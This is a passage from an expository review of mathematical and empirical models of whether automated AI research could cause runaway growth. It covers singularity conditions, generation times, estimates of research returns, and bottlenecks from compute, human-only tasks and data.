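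In Burtsev's basic model, extra money and chips speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop has crossed the threshold. Crossing it might not be visible at first either. The delay also limits how fast growth can be, because the effects of an improvement can multiply by no more than roughly the reproduction number in each cycle, however fast the research goes. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, they can at most double every six months.

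Burtsev also runs scenarios with a fixed limit to capability. He places the threshold for broadly competent AI halfway to the limit and the threshold for much stronger AI at 80%. Without feedback, his model reaches them after 24 and 96 years. With feedback too weak to cross the critical value, it takes 21 and 74 years. With the strongest feedback, it reaches the first after 4.5 years and the second less than six months later. All the curves approach the same limit, and in each case the reproduction number eventually drops towards zero because σ grows without bound near the limit. No direct estimates of feedback strength exist, so Burtsev chose values that show different kinds of behaviour, and the times aren't forecasts.

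A group of companies can cross the threshold even if none of them would do so alone. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units at the same company and 0.4 at the other, which copies or buys the result. Each company's own loop is below the threshold of 1, but the combined gain is 1.1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for different sectors of research. It also includes the loop in which higher output pays for more research, which a model with fixed chips leaves out.

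### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Models of infinite growth in finite time are older than the economists' versions. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that a constant number of human computer scientists halved the cost of computing every four years. He then added a budget of R per year for artificial ones, where R = 1 would buy as many as the whole human community at the starting price. When the artificial community is as large as the human one, the halving time drops from four years to two, and it keeps dropping as more machines join.

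In Solomonoff's combined equation, the artificial community's rate of increase depends on the square of its size, much like p = 2 in the standard model. By his figures, the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years with R = 1, 11.11 years with R = 0.1, and 21.51 years with R = 0.01. Cutting the budget term, R, a hundredfold only delays the singularity. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, but he still expected at least hundredfold growth over the 11 years in the R = 0.1 case.

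Ord condenses Solomonoff's model into a series that Yudkowsky also used, in which successive doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼, … years, for a total of 4 years. Solomonoff's own version is slower and depends on how much people spend.

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumptions that would still give a singularity. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and knowledge makes them faster. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed, as it does in a steady Moore's law, the model reaches infinity. He called this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. The singularity disappeared when he made total computing power proportional to knowledge, but returned when he made it proportional to the square of knowledge.

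Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) then showed that any exponent p above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. With the same starting pace as in the table, the singularity comes after 10 years if p = 1.1 and after 100 years if p = 1.01. When Moravec multiplied x by 1 + log x instead of raising it to a power, growth was extremely fast but never reached infinity.

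### Ord's growth between exponential and infinite

In the standard model, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a consequence of using a power of A. He replaces cA^p with a general function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A), and adds up the time needed for each small increase in A:

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level upwards.

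If f(A) is always positive, there is a singularity exactly when the total is finite. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, so there is no singularity, but A still outgrows every exponential because its logarithm grows exponentially. Starting from 10, A has passed 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two, and 10^20 after three.

Growth under A log A differs from hyperbolic growth because its doubling times shrink more slowly, roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times is infinite, so A keeps doubling but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

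Ord describes one way this equation might arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and they benefit a little from each other's work so that each one's productivity is proportional to log A, then their combined output is proportional to A log A. He admits that a slight rise in the difficulty of research could easily spoil this result. He thinks the possibility would be little more than an interesting footnote if research really were a continuous process.

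### Why the length of each turn matters

Research isn't continuous, because someone has to design, train and test a better model before it can help to build the next one. A more realistic equation gives the change from one generation to the next:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

If A grows at the rate f(A) = A² in continuous time, starting from 1, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. In separate steps, where each step adds A² to A, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, and it remains finite after any number of steps. If each generation takes the same time, no amount of improvement per generation can therefore produce a singularity.

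Infinite growth in finite time therefore needs infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord calls the time that one full turn of the loop takes the generation time, and he proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the following two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum.
- The improvements have an infinite sum.

Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition because they add up to one year. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on also approach zero, but they don't meet the condition because their sum grows without limit. A loop with these times would complete about 12,000 turns in ten years and then continue.

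A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met. In one of Ord's examples, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, but this enormous growth does not produce a singularity. A singularity does occur in another example, where the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A.

These examples also show that knowing whether a growth curve has a singularity may be of little help in predicting the next few years. In Ord's second example, A becomes infinite after about a hundred years but rises by only about 69 in the first fifty. The sequence that started 1, 2, 6, 42 never becomes infinite, but with six months per generation it passes three million in two and a half years. Ord's result is a good reason to drop literal infinity from the argument but, as he says himself, it is no reason to expect slow progress. Even if AI only made research ten times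 faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### What ends the super-exponential phase

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A loop that improves the software tools around a model may take seconds, but it leaves the model unchanged and would probably run out of improvements quickly. Developing better ways to train a model takes months, and developing the successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. AI might shorten all of these loops considerably, but he expects each to have some minimum duration.

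Suppose that every turn of the loop multiplies software quality by 1.5. The first turn takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If this continued forever, infinitely many turns would fit into ten years. Now suppose that no turn can take less than a month. The loop reaches this minimum after 24 turns and a little over nine years, when software quality is about 17,000 times its starting level. From then on, software quality grows exponentially, by a factor of about 130 a year, compared with 1.5 in the first year.

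Ord describes a possible intelligence explosion in which progress is exponential at first, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at first. It finally levels off in an S-curve as capability approaches its ceiling.

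This sequence depends on each turn improving software by a roughly constant percentage, which Ord considers plausible but doesn't try to prove. If each turn added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear once generation time reached its minimum. If the percentage gain kept rising from one turn to the next, growth would remain faster than exponential even at the minimum generation time. The minimum rules out a singularity in all three cases.

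The training data, the type of algorithm or the hardware might limit growth long before any limit on intelligence itself does. Runaway growth could also stall before reaching these limits because the system becomes too large or complex to keep improving.

### What no equation can settle

The equations show which conditions lead to runaway, steady or levelling growth. But the value of r, the height of the ceiling and the minimum generation time for AI research can't be derived from Jones's equation. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill regard the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in their model. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

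Measuring part of the curve would be of limited help, because whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole relationship between A and its growth. Ord gives the example of capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Rising growth rates lead to a singularity in the standard model, but this pattern would never produce one, even if it continued indefinitely. Values of p just above and below 1 are also hard to distinguish early on. In the table, the curves for p = 0.9 and p = 1.1 differ by about 10% after a year, but the curve for 1.1 becomes infinite after ten years.

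The apparent shape of growth also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential on the underlying scale of playing strength. Taking a logarithm doesn't remove a singularity, since if A becomes infinite, so does log A, but other conversions do. For example, if a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, its reliability has merely reached 100% on that kind of task. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon, which could in principle become infinite for a system that never failed at routine computer work but still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

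He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. That seems sensible, since generation time is easier to define than intelligence and easier to measure than r.

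## What past research suggests about diminishing returns

Researchers estimate r from the history of a technology, by comparing how fast the technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If past growth was roughly steady,

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L).

For example, if software quality doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r was 1.5.

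The same number also measures how much more work each doubling takes than the one before. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month about running AI more efficiently. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the next takes 6 and the one after that takes 18. The work triples each time but the workforce only doubles, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. This gives an r of about 0.63. If the work grew by only 50% each time, r would be about 1.7, and the doublings would get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months.

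### Chips and crops

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) collects much of the economic evidence that research gets harder as a field advances. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 it took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing the research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers. Even on their most conservative measure, effort rose eightfold.

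Chips easily pass the test for acceleration, even though ideas got harder to find. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of the technology, which means r was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the type of chip that AI companies use. These figures are somewhat high because the spending paid for equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour can grow.

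Corn gives the opposite result. Yields of four major US crops rose by about 1.5% a year on average, while research effort on corn seed grew by 7.8% a year between 1969 and 2009. That implies an r of about 0.2, and a loop with returns like these would slow down almost at once. Returns look no better in medicine, where drug companies increased their research effort ninefold but the number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year showed very little trend. Since r varies so much between fields, we can't use a general rule that ideas get harder to find to predict whether AI software would behave more like chips or more like corn.

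### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months. Epoch compared this with growth in the number of researchers and estimated an r of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

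For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson made a rougher estimate of 4 by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. They warn readers not to take the estimate very seriously.

They then adjusted the estimates for an intelligence explosion. Improvements made after a model's main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and gains in capability might plausibly double it again, so they estimated r at about 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are large enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

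Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). Ho and Whitfill counted the papers published each year on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and compared these counts with estimates of how fast training efficiency improved in each field. (Chan and colleagues say the count was of authors, not papers.) They used a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

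Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, starts just above 1, the threshold below which the loop would slow down. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, both extend below 1. A weakness of all three estimates is that they had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume that the rate was constant.

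Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers, using OpenAI data from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model training became about three times as efficient each year. If staff were the only input to research, r would be 1.3. But they estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research budget, so they give it a two-thirds weight in their measure of research input. On that measure, r is just below 1.

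### From r to a tenfold acceleration

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Under full automation, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

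They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

However, the same series predicts infinite progress after 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. In this kind of model, the tenfold speed-up always comes nine-tenths of the way to that date. The model must therefore fail within about two months of the tenfold speed-up, and it could fail earlier. Reaching that speed-up requires software quality to rise to about 370 times its starting level on the same chips, with no fall in r along the way.

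The acceleration is also smaller over the whole period than at the end. The nine doublings take 17 months, compared with 40 months at today's pace.

The starting pace is debatable too. Chan's calculation begins at today's pace, although full automation would suddenly add a huge number of researchers. Eth and Davidson guess that the first doubling might then take only a month or two. If it took one month, the tenfold speed-up would come in less than four months. But developers reached today's pace with a rapidly growing stock of chips, and they might not be able to match it with a fixed stock.

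A λ of 1.40 is hard to accept if λ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. It means doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, but if they duplicate work, output should at most double. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic, though some economists have considered such values, and Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on the right one. Ho and Whitfill think their data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately with confidence, but they hope the ratio of the two is more reliable.

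The ratio r alone doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates. In the table, r stays at Chan's value of about 1.39 and the first doubling always takes 4.5 months, while only λ and β change.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenfold speed-up after | Increase in software quality by then | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | 370 times | 19 months |
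| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months | 3,900 times | 26 months |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 87% | 30 months | 61,000 times | 33 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months | 15 million times | 49 months |

At λ = 0.5, progress still accelerates, but it becomes ten times as fast only if software can improve 15-million-fold without new chips. The result then depends much more on how far software is from its limit. So an r above 1 is weak evidence for a tenfold acceleration unless we also know something about λ.

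### Biases in the estimates

The most serious upward bias comes from compute, which grew very fast throughout the period these estimates cover and may explain some of the progress attributed to researchers. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill assume for OpenAI, then doubling the number of researchers without adding chips increases research input by only 26%. Every estimate of r would have to be divided by three, lowering the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. The right correction depends on how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this from data on four AI companies.

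Growing compute may also have made discoveries easier. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in scale gave researchers a new set of easy improvements that had previously been out of reach. With a fixed stock of chips, that supply would end. In image recognition, estimates of progress can depend heavily on the measure used. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to train a system to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, compared with every nine months in Epoch's analysis. Using 16 months instead of nine would cut Epoch's r from 1.4 to about 0.8.

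Estimates of r based on counts of papers or authors could be too high or too low. A count that covers only language-model papers omits useful work from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a type of connection between layers that owes much to computer vision research. But counting all vision papers would include a lot of irrelevant work. Leaving research out skews the estimate only if that research grew faster or slower than the research in the count. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than the AI companies did, in which case their estimate of r for OpenAI is too low.

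In Bloom's crop data, the estimate of r for cotton depends heavily on which research we count. Research effort rose 10.6-fold between 1969 and 2009 if we count only work on seeds, but 1.7-fold if we include crop protection. Assuming that cotton yields grew at the four-crop average of 1.5% a year, r is about 0.25 on the narrow definition and about 1.2 on the broad one.

Another problem is that the estimates for AI measure training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both, so the estimates could be too high or too low. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the cost of running a language model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, which is faster than most estimates of progress in training efficiency. But that figure partly reflects cheaper hardware and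 lower profit margins.

Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover only the main training run, which leaves out gains from later fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. In particular domains, one such change can often improve a model as much as using five times the training compute. Capability gains might raise r further. There is no reason to expect these omissions to cancel out the effect of growing compute.

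### Gains that appear only at large scale

Progress in language models is difficult to measure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that different assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

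Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that suggest the compute needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The first two figures are for training, while the third is for inference and, according to the post, mostly reflects distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

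Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same standard. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The separate gains, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, multiplied to a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes achieved only 7.9-fold in combination. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and a design that uses only part of the network at a time brought the total to 76-fold.

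Most of the missing progress seems to come from inventions that help large models more than small ones. As Gundlach and colleagues trained larger models to a higher standard, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They extrapolated this trend to the compute developers used in 2023 and estimated that switching to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied that gain by 3.7. Including smaller improvements, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly 12 doublings, of which more than ten came from those two changes.

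The extrapolation covers a huge distance, since the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million weights. A modest error in the LSTM trend would change the total considerably. The experiments also leave out data selection and everything developed after 2023. Still, Gundlach and colleagues observed the transformer's advantage growing within the range they tested.

If this is right, part of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries was the growing value of a few old ones. The measured rate of progress then depends on which older design the new models are compared with. In one example, developers train ever-larger transformers that use only part of the network at a time. These models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they show no progress when compared with ordinary transformers of the same size, because they are always about twice as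 efficient.

Because r depends on the number of doublings in the estimated gain, some large corrections to that gain change r only modestly. Gundlach and colleagues mention Whitfill's argument that the 22,000-fold estimate might be ten times too high. Assuming the same growth in papers, correcting for that would lower r for language models from 1.9 to about 1.5. But replacing 22,000 with the 76-fold gain available to small models would lower r to about 0.8.

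That last figure is probably too pessimistic for a company with today's chips. If its AI researchers discovered another design like the transformer, the company could immediately use it at large scale and get most of the benefit. But it would miss the extra gains that old discoveries bring as models grow. It might also have trouble recognising the new design, because such a design can look unremarkable in a small test.

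### Experiments that could improve the estimates

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the available historical data. They propose experiments to find out how much software progress comes from better data, how much researchers can achieve with different compute budgets, and how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), an early study of data's role, compares the gains from better models since GPT-2 with the gains from better training text. The 2019 text collection had only about 9 billion tokens from web pages popular on Reddit. Newer collections draw on the whole internet and use trained classifiers to select text likely to improve a model. Better data contributed more than better models, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that most AI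 progress in those years was just data engineering. Ho and Whitfill say a large role for data could make a software-driven explosion less likely. It wouldn't rule one out, since AI systems can also filter, check and generate text.

The scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some evidence on how small and large runs differ, although they stop far below the size of a frontier model. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned compute budgets to researchers and compared how much they improved the software. Such a trial would come closest to measuring the r that matters for a fixed stock of chips, but a convincing one would be expensive because testing an improvement at frontier scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model.

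## Whether compute, data, training time or unautomated tasks would stall the loop

An r above 1 leads to acceleration only if nothing except research labour is in short supply. Automated researchers would need chips for experiments, and data and time to train each new model. Some parts of research might also still need people. Chan and colleagues discuss all four bottlenecks but find no decisive evidence about any of them.

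The effect of a bottleneck depends on whether better software relieves it. If it does, the bottleneck slows progress, but the loop can still speed up. If it doesn't, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. A fixed supply of chips for experiments could stop acceleration this way, and so could tasks that AI never learns to do. Long training runs would mainly cause delay, and a shortage of data would probably limit which fields the loop reaches.

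### When labour can replace compute

If a company's AI workforce grew a hundredfold while its experimental compute stayed the same, the researchers could partly make up for the shortage of compute by choosing experiments more carefully, designing them better or running smaller ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ (not Burtsev's σ), measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

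Economists usually represent this with the formula

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where F is total research input, K is experimental compute, L is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens to F if compute and labour have equal weight and only labour grows.

| σ | Research input after labour grows 100-fold | Limit with unlimited labour |
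|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of one limits the progress that adding more of the other can produce. That limit can be very high. At σ = 0.9, a hundredfold increase in labour has almost as much effect as at σ = 1, so there could be a large burst of progress before compute became the main constraint.

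Whitfill and Wu replace L with F in Jones's equation and work out when growth would accelerate. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 if compute has two-thirds of the weight. If σ is below 1, growth keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

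### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using.

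Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If they were replacing labour with compute, the two must be good substitutes. On this reading, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, well above 1.

But the companies' models were also growing. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the best current model, a company needs more compute every year just to run the same number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers would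 achieve nothing without more experiments.

There is some reason to prefer the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, yet it changes it completely. But the second estimate relies on weaker data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

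Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took only 10%. A true ratio far from one-third would not affect either estimate of σ if it stayed constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

The first estimate also has problems. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but in one check that calculates compute prices differently, the first σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89. This is just below the threshold of 1, although the margin of error extends above it. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. Whitfill and Wu identify the question that matters, whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, but they can't answer it with their data.

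### Learning from smaller experiments

Experiments might not need to be anywhere near frontier size. If researchers can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu show that this doesn't change the condition for an explosion as long as that ratio stays fixed. The company gets a large one-time increase in useful experiments, but its growing workforce then reaches the new, higher limit on how many it can run. To keep accelerating, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, learning from runs a thousandth of full size, then a ten-thousandth, and so on.

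Researchers already train models at several small sizes, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict how a much larger model will perform. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these predictions. A company with millions of AI researchers and too few chips would have a strong incentive to do that research.

However, small experiments can miss much of a new algorithm's benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues which found that better algorithms have made training about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. Measured in doublings of efficiency, a small-scale test would have shown less than half the progress. Researchers might have predicted some of the rest by comparing models of several small sizes, but only if the trend continued far beyond the models they tested.

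Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could also get around the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same algorithms also make frontier training more efficient. If a company uses that gain to train a better model, each near-frontier experiment still takes the same share of its chips.

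A company could instead use the gain to train an equally good model with less compute. Each near-frontier experiment would then need fewer chips, so the company could run more experiments, but it would give up the better model it could have trained. It is unclear how far a company could get by alternating between using less compute and training better models, and neither paper models that choice.

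Fixed compute could therefore stop a software-driven acceleration, but nobody has shown that it would. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to learn more. Companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would only be opinions, but these managers regularly choose between hiring people and buying chips.

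### Tasks that still need people

Even with plenty of compute, progress could depend on work that AI can't do. When some tasks become fast and cheap, the others take up a growing share of the total time and cost, which economists call the Baumol effect. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) gives a reason to expect this in research. It describes AI as a tool for people who exercise judgement, and says that current systems couldn't derive general relativity by themselves.

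*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates how much the remaining human work would limit research. Suppose AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks with unlimited speed, and all the human researchers move to the other tasks. Total research output can then rise to at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the humans would produce alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If σ is zero, automating 90% of tasks raises output at most tenfold, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. At the paper's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold, and automating 99% of tasks raises it to about 134,000-fold. These are high ceilings, but a growing AI workforce will eventually reach any ceiling that doesn't move.

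The paper begins with the objection that a crowd of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. The standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper finds this implausible, so its model divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

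Growth keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of AI researchers have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of it. To express this in the notation of the standard model, let efficiency rise in proportion to A^η, and let the share of tasks that need people fall in proportion to A^(−μ). The two conditions are then

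λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

The left-hand sides are the returns to research for efficiency and for capability. The paper estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold.

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. The paper uses the 96 tasks with human completion times in METR's test of time horizons. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. It then fits a curve to how human working time is divided between short and long tasks. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of that growth to software. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

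These central estimates are both above 1, but very uncertain. The paper drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The paper notes that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in outcomes, more than the other five inputs combined.

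The capability estimate may be less reliable than it appears. The model measures difficulty only by task length, but choosing a research direction might take an hour and still be harder for an AI than a week of programming. The result also depends on how easily tasks can substitute for each other. When σ is zero, the same inputs give capability returns of 1.35. If the curve for task lengths is also at the least favourable end of the paper's range, the returns fall to about 0.5.

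The paper acknowledges several limits. Within each task, it treats better work as interchangeable with cheaper work, so the objection about the students and Radford applies there too. It leaves out experimental compute, so the 49% doesn't account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. In its model, some tasks always need people, so it can't show what would happen under full automation.

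The last few tasks might also take much longer to automate than the earlier ones. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which businesses use data to automate more tasks. Even when the economy eventually becomes fully automated, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share were proportional to 1/time, for example, and one halving took a year, the next two would take two years and four years. AI research could follow a different path, but if it followed this one, the remaining human work could hold back a loop that needed rapid automation to keep accelerating. The model economy can still grow explosively if it keeps adding capital, which a software loop on fixed chips can't do.

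### Feedback from other fields

Progress in other fields can also speed up AI research. For example, AI might help engineers design better chips, which could run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive if this feedback and the extra research funded by higher economic output together outweigh diminishing returns.

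Two fields can combine like the two companies in the earlier example, even if they affect each other unequally. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.2%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up software progress by 0.5% and chip progress by 0.6%. Neither technology can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. The strength of the whole network is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix containing these four numbers, which is the factor by which the effect eventually grows with each round of feedback. Here it is about 1.03, just above the threshold of 1. Without the 0.2% effect of software on chips, it would be 0.8.

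In a simple simulation in the paper, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The paper also finds that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but Chan and colleagues say there is no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would hold back progress.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are subjective estimates, and they aren't independent support for the simulation, because they draw on mathematical work by two of the simulation's co-authors.

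This suggests that a compute bottleneck might not last, since AI could help make more and better chips, though only at the slower pace of the hardware loop. It doesn't show that software can overcome the bottleneck on a fixed stock of chips.

### Data and fast feedback

AI companies have trained their models mostly on text from the internet and examples from human experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. Experts may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that outperform them.

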